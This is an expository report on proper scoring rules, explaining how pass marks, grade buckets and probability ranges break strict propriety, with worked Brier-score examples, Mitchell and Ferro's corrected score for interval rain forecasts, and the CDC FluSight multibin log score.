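# Threshold and Bucketed Scores and the Loss of Strict Propriety

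## What strict propriety is and how a cutoff breaks it

A scoring rule is a formula that gives a probability forecast a numerical score based on the stated probability and whether the event happened. Meteorologists devised the first scoring rules to judge weather forecasts. Economists now use them to measure what people believe, and statisticians use them to fit and compare models. The rules in common use are strictly proper, which means a forecaster can get the best score on average only by reporting the probability they actually believe.

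That guarantee covers the score itself but not results derived from it, and forecasters usually receive a derived result, such as a pass, a grade or a prize. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) note that payment by proper score is rare outside experimental laboratories, and that most real forecasting settings are competitions in which only the highest-ranked forecasters win anything.

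In this report, the payoff is what the forecaster receives or cares about. A cutoff is a value of the score at which the payoff jumps, and a bucket is a range of reports or scores that all count the same. A misreport is a probability that the forecaster states in place of their true belief because it raises their expected payoff. A strictly proper score on its own gives the forecaster no incentive to misreport, but adding a cutoff or bucket often creates one.

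### The Brier score for one event

The oldest of these rules came from a dispute over how to grade weather forecasters. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, observed that a forecaster may end up "hedging" or "playing the system" because working out how a forecast will affect the grade is often easier than analysing the weather. Brier wanted a grade that gave forecasters no reason to do this, at least when they stated their forecasts as probabilities.

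For a single yes/no event, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Low is good. (Brier's own version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" together, so it runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1.) Write p for the forecaster's belief and r for the report. The score is (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it does not, so the forecaster expects

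p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r².

Differentiating the expected score with respect to r gives −2p(1 − r) + 2(1 − p)r, which simplifies to 2(r − p). The slope is negative when the report is below the belief and positive when it is above, so the expected score is lowest only at r = p, and the honest report is better than any other.

A rearrangement of the same expression shows how much worse. The expected Brier score equals

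p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event, and no report can reduce it. The second is the added penalty for misreporting. A forecaster who believes 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 from reporting 0.6, and 0.25 from reporting either 0.5 or 0.7. Small misreports therefore raise the expected penalty very little, and a small reward from elsewhere can outweigh the increase.

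In general, a score is proper if the honest report is among the reports with the best expected score, whatever the forecaster believes, and strictly proper if it is the only one. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the idea, in 1956. A rule that gives every report the same score is proper but not strictly proper, because every report ties with the honest one. Fang, Stinchcombe and Whinston (2010), in *Proper scoring rules with arbitrary value functions*, give a more useful example. For a yes/no event, it amounts to awarding one point if the forecaster put more than half the probability on what happened. Forecasters who believe the probability is 0.7 expect 0.7 points whether they report 0.7, 0.51 or 0.99.

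The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and higher is better. It is also strictly proper. It has no lower bound, so a forecaster who gives probability zero to something that happens scores minus infinity.

### What a point has to be worth

Now suppose the forecaster receives a payoff computed from the score. To keep "more" meaning "better", turn the Brier score round and award 1 minus the Brier score in points. The forecaster earns a = 1 − (1 − r)² points if the event happens and b = 1 − r² points if it does not. Some function f converts points into payoff, so the expected payoff is

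p·f(a) + (1 − p)·f(b).

If f is smooth, the slope of this in r is 2p(1 − r)f′(a) − 2(1 − p)r·f′(b). Put the honest report r = p into it and the slope becomes

2p(1 − p)[f′(a) − f′(b)].

Honesty can be optimal only if that is zero, which for any belief short of certainty means f′(a) = f′(b). Here f′(a) is the value of one extra point to a forecaster who already has a points, so an extra point must be worth the same whether or not the event happens. If it is worth more when the event happens, the forecaster gains by reporting a little above their belief, because that shifts points to the case where they are worth more. When the payoff depends on a total over several questions, the two values need only be equal on average over the uncertain results of the other questions.

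Any straight line with positive slope passes this test, since a point is then worth the same at every score. Similarly, Waghmare and Ziegel state that multiplying a score by a positive constant, or adding an amount that depends only on the outcome, does not change the best report. A teacher can mark forecasts out of 100 instead of out of 1, and give every forecaster a bonus on rainy days, without giving anyone a reason to report dishonestly.

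Some functions that aren't straight lines also pass the test. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, shows that with only two possible outcomes, the Brier and log scores always rank forecasts in the same order. An increasing function therefore turns the Brier score into the log score: f(s) = log(1 − √(1 − s)), where s is the number of points. This function is strongly curved, but honesty is still strictly best because the resulting payoff is the log score. The function passes the test because an extra point is worth 1/(2x(1 − x)), where x is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and this value is the same at x = p and x = 1 − p.

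The exception holds only for a single question with two possible answers. Bickel finds that with three or more possible answers, the log and Brier scores rank some forecasts differently, so no function can convert one into the other. The conversion also fails when scores are added across several questions, because a sum of log scores is not a function of a sum of Brier scores.

Curvature can also come from how the forecaster values money. If points are paid out proportionally in cash, but the second hundred dollars matters less to the forecaster than the first, then the function f in the derivation is the forecaster's utility, and the same condition fails in the same way. Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy worked this out in 1970. According to Bickel's summary, a risk-seeking forecaster reports a probability closer to 0 or 1 than they believe, and a risk-averse one reports a probability closer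 to the middle. In a follow-up the next year, Winkler and Murphy calculated a case in which a risk-averse forecaster who believes the probability is 0.9 does best to report about 0.64.

Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, prove the hedging result for a broad class of strictly proper scores. The best report weights each outcome's probability by how much the forecaster would value extra money if that outcome occurred. A risk-averse forecaster has more money when the more likely outcome occurs, values extra money less in that case, and so reports a probability closer to one half.

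A forecaster who likes risk can do better by misreporting even when the equal-value condition holds. *Comonotonic Proper Scoring Rules to Measure Ambiguity and Subjective Beliefs* (Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker, 2011) gives the example of a forecaster who believes 0.5 and whose utility rises steeply with the number of points. Reporting 0.5 earns 0.75 points for certain, so an extra point is worth the same whether or not the event happens, and the slope of expected utility is zero. But the honest report is a local minimum. The forecaster does best by reporting 0.14 or 0.86, which gambles between a very good score and a very poor one.

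Bickel's calculations suggest that ordinary attitudes to risk often move a forecaster's best report only a little. When the forecaster's utility function is known, Fang and colleagues show that the distortion can be removed by paying an amount whose utility equals the score. Sandroni and Shmaya avoid needing to know the utility function by paying in chances of a larger prize. Bickel's reassurance doesn't extend to a cutoff, because a step is far from a gentle curve. Fang and colleagues' repair doesn't either, because it needs a function that can be inverted to recover the score from the payoff, and many different scores produce the same "pass".

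### Payoffs with only a few values

Pass marks, letter grades and prize lists all limit the payoff to finitely many values. A scoring rule with finitely many payoffs cannot be strictly proper over all probabilities, however it assigns them.

If a score has only k possible payoffs, each report gives the forecaster one of at most k² pairs (u, v), where u is the payoff if the event happens and v is the payoff if it does not. A forecaster with belief p expects a payoff of pu + (1 − p)v from that pair, which is a straight line when plotted against p. The forecaster picks the available line that is highest at their own belief, so the graph of the best attainable expected payoff is made of finitely many straight segments, with a corner wherever one line overtakes another. Along each segment a single pair is best, and a report that earns this pair is a best report for every belief in that stretch.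 Strict propriety would require a different best report for each of those beliefs.

The argument is a special case of a theorem by Gneiting and Raftery (2004). *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* shows that when a score is strictly proper, the honest forecaster's expected score must be a strictly convex function of belief, which means that its curve bends upwards throughout, with no straight stretch. The curve for Brier points, the parabola 1 − p(1 − p), is strictly convex, but a chain of straight segments is not. Adding more questions increases the number of possible pairs but keeps it finite, so the curve still consists of straight segments. Such a score can be strictly proper only if the forecaster's possible beliefs are restricted. For example, if the forecaster can only believe 0.2 or 0.8, a plain pass or fail can separate the two.

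A coarse payoff always breaks strict propriety, but the failure can be mild or serious. In the mild case, the honest report is still among the best, but other reports do equally well. The rule is then proper but not strictly proper. An honest forecaster gives nothing up, but the reader of the forecast learns only which range the belief lies in. Rules that take reports in buckets can still be proper, as some rules for rain forecasts are. In the serious case, forecasters who report their true belief get a lower expected payoff than they could get by reporting something else.

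A pass mark on a single question can give a dishonest report the same chance of passing as an honest one, or a better chance. Suppose a forecaster passes if the Brier score is 0.16 or lower. Reports of 0.6 and above then pass if the event happens, reports of 0.4 and below pass if it does not, and reports in between always fail. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 has a 70% chance of passing whether they report 0.7 or 0.9. A forecaster who believes it is 0.55 is certain to fail by reporting 0.55, which scores 0.2025 or 0.3025, but would have a 55% chance of passing by reporting 0.6.

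The exact wording of such a rule can decide which case applies. If passing requires a Brier score below 0.25, the honest report ties with other reports for the best chance of passing, except when the belief is exactly one half. If a score of exactly 0.25 also passes, a report of 0.5 always passes, so it beats the honest report for every other belief short of certainty.

### Ten questions and a pass mark

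Most real cutoffs apply to an average or a total, where the gain from misreporting is less obvious. Suppose a forecaster correctly believes that each of ten independent events has probability 0.6. An event that happens is a hit. The forecaster passes if the average Brier score over the ten events is at most 0.21.

With honest reports, each hit scores 0.16 and each miss 0.36, so k hits give an average of 0.36 − 0.02k. Seven hits give 0.22, which fails, and eight give 0.20, which passes. The chance of eight or more hits is 16.7%. If the forecaster instead reports 0.7 on every question, a hit scores 0.09 and a miss 0.49, so the average is 0.49 − 0.04k. Seven hits now give exactly 0.21, which passes, and the chance of seven or more is 38.2%. Reporting 0.7 therefore more than doubles the chance of passing, even though it worsens the expected Brier score from 0.24 to 0.25.

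With a pass mark of 0.25, a different misreport is more likely to pass than honest reporting. Honest reports pass with six or more hits, which happens 63.3% of the time. Reporting 0.5 on every question always passes, because each question then scores 0.25 whatever the outcome.

| Report on all ten questions | Expected average Brier score (low is good) | Chance of passing at 0.21 | Chance of passing at 0.25 |
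|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.6 (honest) | 0.24 | 16.7% | 63.3% |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 38.2% | 63.3% |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 16.7% | 38.2% |

This happens because the report also changes the spread of the scores. The scores for a hit and a miss differ by 2r − 1, which is 0.2 for a report of 0.6, 0.4 for a report of 0.7 and 0 for a report of 0.5. At the 0.21 mark, a forecaster who honestly reports 0.6 expects to fall short by 0.03, about one standard deviation of the average score. Reporting 0.7 raises the expected shortfall to 0.04 but doubles the standard deviation, so the forecaster needs less luck to pass, and a hard cutoff like this one rewards exaggeration. At the 0.25 mark, the honest forecaster expects to pass by a small margin and fails only through bad luck. Reporting 0.5 gives up that margin but makes every score exactly 0.25, so the forecaster is certain to pass, and an easy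 cutoff like this one rewards hedging.

Exaggeration can help only up to a point, as the last row of the table shows. If a share h of the events happen and the forecaster reports r every time, the average Brier score is h(1 − h) + (r − h)², which is lowest, at h(1 − h), when r = h. With seven hits out of ten, the lowest possible score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which requires a report of exactly 0.7. With six, it is 0.24, so no report can meet the 0.21 cutoff.

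This calculation does not use the forecaster's belief. If a forecaster believes all ten events have the same probability, above one half, and gives the same report for each, the best report at the 0.21 cutoff is 0.7, whatever that probability is. A forecaster who believes 0.9 should therefore report 0.7, which needs seven hits and passes 98.7% of the time, rather than 0.9, which needs eight and passes 93.0% of the time. A forecaster who believes 0.6 should also report 0.7, though they are much less likely to pass. A reader cannot tell the two forecasters apart from their reports.

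Longer tests reduce the gain from misreporting but don't remove it. With 1,000 such questions and a pass mark of 0.245, a forecaster who believes 0.6 passes about 95% of the time by reporting 0.6 and about 97% of the time by reporting 0.57. The gain is smaller because luck matters much less over 1,000 questions.

### Repeated choices and the gambler's problem

The forecaster in that example fixed all ten reports in advance. If the questions come one at a time, with the score visible, the best misreport depends on the score so far and can be above or below the forecaster's true belief. Suppose the cutoff is an average Brier score of 0.21, so the ten scores may total at most 2.1, and the forecaster believes the last event has a probability of 0.6. If the first nine scores total 1.85, the last can be at most 0.25. A report of 0.5 is then certain to pass, while an honest 0.6 would fail if the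 event didn't happen. If the first nine scores total 2.0, the last can be at most 0.10. An honest report would then fail even if the event happened, because it would score 0.16, but a report of 0.7 would pass in that case.

A standard betting puzzle isolates this effect. A bettor holds 50 and needs 100. Each bet pays even money and wins with probability 0.4, and the bettor may stake any amount they hold until they reach 100 or go broke. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto set the problem in their textbook on reinforcement learning, and *The Gambler's Problem and Beyond* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the exact solution. One best strategy is always to stake everything, or just enough to reach 100 if that is less. From 50, the bettor stakes all 50 and succeeds with probability 0.4. From 75, the bettor stakes 25 and, if that bet loses, stakes the remaining 50, so the overall probability of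 success is 0.64.

Bold betting is best because it minimizes the total amount staked. Each bet loses a fifth of the stake on average, since 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the bettor's expected final holdings are the starting 50 minus a fifth of the expected total staked. The bettor finishes with either 100 or nothing, so the chance of success is the expected final holdings divided by 100. A single bet of 50 loses 10 on average, which leaves expected holdings of 40 and a 40% chance of success. A bettor who stakes 1 at a time stakes about 250 in all on average, and reaches 100 roughly once in 640 million attempts.

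Even the bold strategy lowers the bettor's average holdings, from a guaranteed 50 to 40. It makes sense only because the bettor needs 100, so 50 is worth no more than nothing. A bettor whose payoff rose in proportion to final holdings would not bet at the same odds.

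## Rain forecasts issued as ranges of probability

A probability of rain usually starts as a precise figure. The UK's Met Office runs a set of simulations and counts how many produce the event, so if 6 out of 24 forecast more than 5 mm of rain at some place, the estimated chance is 25%. Forecasts for the public are often coarser. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology's *Clearing up the 'patchy rain'* explains that the Bureau describes the chance of rain as slight, medium, high or very high, with a percentage equivalent. Other forecasts give a range, such as "10 to 20%", or a rounded figure, which is also a range. If a service rounds to the nearest 10%, "20%" stands for any probability from 15% to 25%.

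Mitchell and Ferro, in *Proper Scoring Rules for Interval Probabilistic Forecasts*, worked out how to score forecasts like these. In their model, the forecaster has an exact belief but must publish one range from a fixed list. With so few possible reports, no score can be strictly proper over exact probabilities, but a score can still be proper over ranges. It is proper if the range containing the forecaster's belief always has the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other range has a worse one, except that two ranges tie when the belief is exactly on the edge between them. A misreport is a range that does not contain the forecaster's belief.

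### Scoring the midpoint

The obvious way to score these forecasts is to replace each range with its midpoint and compute the Brier score, for which lower is better. A forecast of "10 to 20%" then counts as 0.15. Mitchell and Ferro prove that this method is proper only if all the ranges have the same width.

The reason follows from the earlier formula for the expected Brier score, which for a belief q and a range with midpoint m is

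q(1 − q) + (m − q)².

The first term is the same for every range, so the forecaster does best by naming the range whose midpoint is closest to q. The best choice changes from one range to the next at the average of their midpoints. If the lower range has width v and the upper one has width w, this average lies (w − v)/4 above the edge between them. It falls on the edge when the widths are equal and inside the wider range otherwise. A forecaster whose belief lies between the edge and this average does better by naming the narrower range, even though the belief lies in the wider one.

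Suppose the ranges are 0–0.1, 0.1–0.5 and 0.5–1. Their midpoints are 0.05, 0.3 and 0.75, so the best range to report changes at 0.175 and 0.525 instead of at 0.1 and 0.5. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.15 expects a score of 0.15 from reporting the correct range, 0.1–0.5, and 0.1375 from reporting the lowest range. Lower scores are better, so the forecaster does best by publishing "0 to 10%" while believing 15%.

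Choosing a different point inside each range helps only in special cases. Mitchell and Ferro's conditions imply, for example, that a point one third of the way up each range works only if each range is twice as wide as the one below it.

Forecasts rounded to the nearest figure on a fixed list are easier to score. Each edge lies halfway between two published figures, and a forecaster judged by the ordinary Brier score of the published figure would switch from one figure to the next exactly at that edge, even if the figures are unevenly spaced. This doesn't hold for the log score, under which a forecaster choosing between 10% and 20% would switch at about 14.5%, although the edge is at 15%.

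### A score that switches at the edge

Mitchell and Ferro's corrected score works for ranges of any width. Let X be 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

(X − lower edge)(X − upper edge),

and low is still good. This equals the Brier score of the midpoint minus the square of half the range's width. The subtraction removes the bias against wide ranges. A forecaster whose belief lies on the edge of a range is half a width away from its midpoint, so the midpoint method adds a larger penalty if the range is wide. If all the ranges have the same width, the correction subtracts the same amount from each and doesn't affect the forecaster's choice.

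The table compares the two methods for the three ranges above.

| Range | Midpoint score if it rains | Midpoint score if dry | Expected midpoint score at belief 0.15 | Corrected score if it rains | Corrected score if dry | Expected corrected score at belief 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1 | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.1375 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.135 |
| 0.1–0.5 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
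| 0.5–1 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 0.4875 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.425 |

Under the corrected score, a forecaster with belief q expects a score of 0.9q for choosing the lowest range and 0.05 + 0.4q for choosing the middle one. These are equal when q is exactly 0.1. The expected scores for the middle and top ranges are equal when q is exactly 0.5.

A short calculation shows why this always works. The expected corrected score is

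q(1 − q) + (q − lower edge)(q − upper edge).

The product at the end is negative when q lies inside the range, zero when q is on an edge, and positive when q lies outside. The expected score is therefore below q(1 − q) only for the range that contains the belief.

### The general form of a proper score for ranges

The corrected Brier score is one of many proper scores for ranges. Mitchell and Ferro derive the general form of these scores from the single requirement that a forecaster whose belief lies exactly on the edge between two ranges must be indifferent between them.

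Take two neighbouring ranges that meet at an edge a. The lower range must have the better expected score for beliefs just below a, and the upper range must have the better one for beliefs just above it. Expected scores change continuously with belief, so the two must be equal at a itself. Now suppose that moving up one range changes the forecaster's score by R if it rains and by D if it doesn't. Indifference at the edge means that

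aR + (1 − a)D = 0.

Every solution has the form R = −γ(1 − a) and D = γa for some number γ, so the change in score is −γ(X − a). A forecaster with belief q expects a change of −γ(q − a). Lower scores are better, so moving up a range must not lower the expected score when q is below the edge a. This means γ cannot be negative. Moving up a range therefore improves the score by γ(X − a), which is a gain of γ(1 − a) if it rains and a loss of γa if it stays dry.

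Adding up these changes from the lowest range gives the theorem. Every strictly proper score for ranges has the form

score = f(X) − the sum of γᵢ(X − aᵢ) over all the edges aᵢ below the named range.

Here f(X) is the score of the lowest range. The scorer can choose it freely, since it depends only on the outcome.

The converse also holds. A forecaster with belief q expects to gain γᵢ(q − aᵢ) by moving past the edge aᵢ. This is a gain for edges below q and a loss for edges above q, so the forecaster should move past only the edges below q. If all the weights are positive, no other range does as well.

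The corrected Brier score weights each edge by the combined width of the two ranges that meet there. In the example, the weights are 0.5 at the lower edge and 0.9 at the upper one. The midpoint method uses the same weights but applies them at 0.175 and 0.525, so it would be a proper score for a forecaster choosing among the ranges 0–0.175, 0.175–0.525 and 0.525–1.

Mitchell and Ferro use the theorem to adapt other scores, including the log score. They start with the score of one representative point in each range, then shift each range's score by a fixed amount, the same whether or not it rains. The shifts are chosen so that neighbouring ranges have equal expected scores when the probability of rain is at the boundary between them. For the Brier score with midpoints, the shifted score simplifies to the product above. They found no similar simplification for the log score.

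A weather service can also use the weights to emphasize the distinctions that matter most. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (2021) proposes such weights for ordered categories such as levels of weather warning. The service fixes the probability at which forecasters should issue a warning and weights each boundary between categories to suit the forecast's use. With many of the measures that weather services now use, the best probability at which to warn instead varies from one forecast to the next.

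A scorer can instead start with the rewards for one outcome. In *A simple integral representation of single-event scoring rules*, Pruss (2026) proves that, when higher scores are better, any reward for the event happening can form part of a proper score as long as it never falls when the stated probability rises. The reward for the event not happening is then essentially fixed, apart from an added constant. Suppose a service awards forecasters 0, 1 or 2 points on rainy days for naming the ranges 0–0.1, 0.1–0.5 or 0.5–1. At a probability of 0.1, a 10% chance of gaining a point must balance a 90% chance of a deduction, so the deduction on dry days is 1/9 of a point. At 0.5 the chances are even, so the further deduction is 1 point. The dry-day scores are therefore 0, −1/9 and −10/9. An exam that asks students to rate their certainty in each answer at one of three levels can use the same kind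 of scheme.

### From ranges to exact probabilities

As the ranges narrow, a range forecast approaches an exact probability, and the sum over edges becomes an integral. Mitchell and Ferro show that the limit is a formula Schervish had found for exact forecasts in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989). Under technical conditions, the formula expresses every proper score for a yes/no event as a weighted sum of single-threshold tests. According to *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009), Shuford and colleagues first studied this representation in 1966, and Schervish later generalised it.

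A single-threshold test depends only on whether the report is above or below some threshold t. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) defines the penalty as 2t if the report is above t and the event does not happen, and 2(1 − t) if the report is below t and the event happens. A report equal to t receives a small fixed penalty, and all other cases receive none. A forecaster with belief q expects a penalty of 2t(1 − q) from reporting above t and 2(1 − t)q from reporting below it. These are equal at q = t, the same indifference condition as before.

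Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, explains the test through a decision about an umbrella. Alice loses 1 unit if she carries an umbrella in the rain and 2 if she carries one on a dry day. Without an umbrella, she loses 4 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. She should take the umbrella if she thinks the probability of rain is above 2/5, so she would take it at 0.5 or 0.9 but leave it at home at 0.3. A test with threshold 2/5 measures, up to a choice of scale, how much she loses by making the wrong choice for the weather.

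If Alice doesn't know which decisions she will face, she can average the losses over many possible thresholds. The Brier score does this with equal weight on every threshold. Suppose a forecaster reports 0.3 and it rains. The report was too low for every decision with a threshold above 0.3, and adding up the penalties 2(1 − t) from t = 0.3 to 1 gives the Brier score, (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49. If it stays dry, adding up the penalties 2t from t = 0 to 0.3 gives 0.3² = 0.09.

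Under the same representation, a proper score is strictly proper exactly when every interval of thresholds, however short, carries some weight. Two reports get different penalties only from tests whose thresholds lie between them, so all reports inside an interval with no weight get the same penalty. A score for ranges is not strictly proper because it puts all its weight on a few edges. For this reason, some rewards for training language models to state their confidence combine many threshold tests.

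Strictly proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasters differently because they weight the thresholds differently. The log score gives a threshold t a weight proportional to 1/(t(1 − t)), which is very large near 0 and 1. Levinstein suggests that this roughly suits someone deciding whether to insure a house against fire, since fire probabilities of 1% and 0.01% call for different decisions. For rain, he prefers a score with more weight near the middle, because few people change their plans based on whether the chance of rain is above or below 5%.

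Dimitriadis and colleagues give an example from solar flare forecasts, using two scores for which lower is better. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better average Brier score than Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193. On the log score, Dublin scored 0.587 and the Korean agency scored infinity, because it had given zero probability to an outcome that occurred. To avoid depending on one set of weights, Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend plotting each forecaster's average penalty at every threshold. A forecaster whose curve is lower everywhere is better on every proper score. In the same data, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's forecasts beat the Korean agency's at every threshold.

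### Questions with more than two outcomes

Choosing a range is like answering a multiple-choice question about a probability. In *Eliciting truthful answers to multiple-choice questions*, Lambert and Shoham (2009) studied such questions in general, with payments that depend on the respondent's answer and on what happens. They found the conditions under which some set of payments makes the truthful answer best.

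With only two outcomes, the condition is that each answer covers a single unbroken range of probabilities. Kahng, Kehne and Procaccia, in *Strategyproof Mean Estimation from Multiple-Choice Questions*, apply this to a university that wants to predict how many applicants will accept its offers. It could ask each applicant whether their chance of accepting is low, medium or high, and refund part of the application fee based on their answer and their eventual decision. No payments would work for a question that asked only whether the chance was between 40% and 60% or outside that range. Each answer's expected payment is a straight line when plotted against the applicant's believed chance of accepting, and two different straight lines cross at most once, so an answer that stops being best at 40% cannot become best again above 60%. Splitting "outside" into "below 40%" and "above 60%" solves the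 problem.

With three outcomes, such as dry weather, rain and snow, a belief consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Each answer covers a region of the triangle, and Lambert and Shoham's condition is that these regions must form a power diagram. In a power diagram, each answer has a point, called a site, and each site has a weight. A belief belongs to the site with the smallest value of squared distance from the belief minus the site's weight. If all the weights are equal, this is the nearest site. Increasing one site's weight enlarges its region and shrinks the neighbouring regions, but the borders remain straight.

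Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, give a short proof of the theorem. Expanding the squared distance from a belief to a site gives one term that depends only on the belief. This term is the same for every site, so it cannot affect how the sites compare. The remaining terms are linear in the belief. An expected payment is also linear in the belief, so power diagrams and payments divide up the beliefs in the same ways.

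The scores for rain ranges illustrate power diagrams in one dimension. The midpoint method gives every midpoint the same weight, so it assigns each belief to the nearest midpoint. The corrected score gives each midpoint a weight equal to the square of half its range's width, which moves the borders to the edges of the published ranges.

With three or more outcomes, some sensible-looking questions have no truthful payments. In an abstract for Caltech's *Bray Theory Workshop*, Lambert describes the power-diagram condition as stronger than convexity, which means that regions can be simple shapes with no dents or gaps and still fail. Suppose a forecaster must choose one of these answers:

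- Snow has a probability of at least 50%.
- Snow is below 50%, and rain is more likely than dry weather.
- Snow is below 50%, and dry weather is at least as likely as rain.

Along the line where snow has a probability of exactly 50%, the snow answer must have the same expected payment as the rain answer where rain is more likely than dry weather, and the same as the dry answer where rain is less likely. Expected payments are linear, so two answers that tie along part of a line tie along all of it. The rain and dry answers must therefore tie with each other along the whole line. They must also tie wherever rain and dry weather are equally likely, which is a second line. The difference between their expected payments is linear, and a linear function that is zero on two different lines in a triangle is zero everywhere. The rain and dry answers must therefore have identical payments, so the forecaster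 has no reason to choose the right one. The service can get the same information truthfully by asking separately whether snow is at least 50% likely and whether rain is more likely than dry weather.

The decomposition into threshold tests does not extend neatly to three or more outcomes either. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) notes that the proper scores that cannot be built from others are then "dense", meaning that every proper score has one of them arbitrarily close to it. No short list of building blocks can replace the threshold tests used for a yes/no event.

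### How often the midpoint method would cause misreports

Mitchell and Ferro also calculated how often the midpoint method would lead a forecaster to name the wrong range, using exact rain probabilities from the UK Met Office and the Australian Bureau of Meteorology. The UK data covered two sites for about two years, with forecasts from 6 to 348 hours ahead. A day counted as wet if at least 1 mm of rain fell. The Australian data covered 18 sites over 290 days, with forecasts from 12 to 156 hours ahead and a threshold of 0.2 mm.

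The UK service had 15 ranges, with edges at 2.5, 5, 10, 20, 25, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 75, 80, 90 and 95%. The Australian service had 13, with edges at 2.5, 7.5 and 15%, then every ten percentage points up to 85%, then at 92.5 and 97.5%. Mitchell and Ferro treated each exact probability as the forecaster's true belief and computed which range would have the best expected midpoint score.

For forecasts 12 hours ahead, the best range was a misreport 5% of the time at Heathrow and 11.5% at Perth. When Mitchell and Ferro applied the Australian ranges to the Heathrow forecasts, the rate was 6%. In all these cases, the misreport was the range next to the correct one. Across sites and forecast lengths, they summarize the rate as roughly 0 to 15%, although they mention rates of up to about 20% when discussing the Australian sites.

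These misreports are calculated for hypothetical range forecasts, and the study contains no evidence that a forecaster at either service misreported a forecast. The percentages describe a forecaster who knows the scoring method and takes every available gain, however small.

Misreports occur where neighbouring ranges differ in width. The Australian ranges differ in width only near 0 and 100%, so the midpoint method moves only six of the switches, each by 0.625 percentage points, and affects less than 4% of the probability scale. Perth's rate of 11.5% is much higher because its forecasts fall disproportionately in these narrow bands near the ends of the scale. The UK ranges also change width in the middle, so misreports there can go in either direction. To get the best expected score, a forecaster who believes 11% should publish "5 to 10%", and one who believes 19% should publish "20 to 25%".

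The edges of the Australian ranges come from rounding to the nearest of 0, 5, 10, 20 and so on up to 90, 95 and 100%, so the ordinary Brier score of these rounded figures would have removed the incentive to misreport. The UK ranges need the corrected score. In the five lowest UK ranges, the only figures that make the best range to report change exactly at the edges are 0, 5, 5, 15 and 25%, which would give the second and third ranges the same score.

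Mitchell and Ferro then compared the forecasters' measured skill under the two methods, on a scale where 0 is the accuracy of a forecast based only on past climate and 1 is perfect accuracy. They found no material difference between the methods at Heathrow or at the 18 Australian sites.

The gains from misreporting are small enough to explain this result. A misreport improves the expected score only when the belief lies between an edge and the nearby switch, where the two ranges have almost the same expected score. With the UK ranges, the improvement is at most 0.0019 on a scale from 0 to 1. If 5% of forecasts are misreports, the average score changes by less than 0.0001.

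Past scores calculated from range midpoints are therefore good enough for judging whether these forecasts beat a simple climate average, or for comparing forecasters whose skill clearly differs. The gains from misreporting are also so small that human forecasters probably would not misreport as often as the calculation implies. But these conclusions apply to narrow ranges of similar width. With the ranges 0–0.1, 0.1–0.5 and 0.5–1, a misreport can improve the expected score by as much as 0.0375, 20 times the largest gain with the UK ranges.

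Even when average skill changes only slightly, individual forecasts can mislead the people who use them. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 11% but publishes "5 to 10%" would mislead someone who takes precautions when the chance is above 10%. Under the midpoint method, "10 to 20%" on the UK list would mean about 11 to 19%, and readers couldn't tell this from the forecast.

Mitchell and Ferro argue that misreporting invalidates comparisons between forecasters, because the scores then measure what forecasters published instead of what they believed. Their own results suggest that this claim is too strong when forecasters differ greatly in skill. The concern is fair when forecasters are similar in skill, especially in comparisons between services that use different ranges, since the ranges determine which beliefs a forecaster would misreport.

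A service could avoid the problem by using ranges of equal width, but ten equal ranges would put a 1% chance of rain and a 9% chance in the same category. The corrected score lets the service keep narrow ranges near 0% and 100%, and takes no more data or effort to compute than the midpoint score.

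## Flu forecasts scored with a tolerance window

A contest can collect detailed forecasts and make them coarser in the scoring, whereas weather services that publish ranges limit what the forecaster can report. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) took the contest approach in FluSight, a flu forecasting contest that began in the 2013/14 season. Research teams submitted weekly forecasts of seven quantities: the level of flu-like illness one, two, three and four weeks ahead, the week the season would start, the week it would peak, and the height of the peak. The CDC measures the illness level as the percentage of outpatient visits that involve flu-like symptoms.

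For each quantity, a team spread its probability over bins. The timing questions had one bin per week. From 2016/17, the bins for illness levels were 0.1 percentage points wide, so a team might assign a probability of 8% to a level between 2.0% and 2.1%.

### Credit for near misses

According to *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health* (2019), CDC judged the first contest qualitatively, adopted the log score in 2014/15 and modified it before the 2015/16 season. The ordinary log score, for which higher is better, depends only on the probability in the bin that turns out to be correct. The modified version, the multibin log score, also counts the probability in nearby bins. If the outcome falls in bin y, the score is

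ln[p(y − d) + … + p(y) + … + p(y + d)],

where p(y) is the probability the team put in bin y, and d is the number of neighbours that count on each side. The best possible score is 0.

CDC's *Forecast Evaluation* gives an example with d = 1. A team gives a probability of 0.2 to the season starting in week 44, 0.3 to week 45 and 0.1 to week 46, and the season starts in week 45. The team scores ln(0.6) = −0.51, while the ordinary log score would be ln(0.3) = −1.20. A team that put no probability in the window scored −10 instead of minus infinity.

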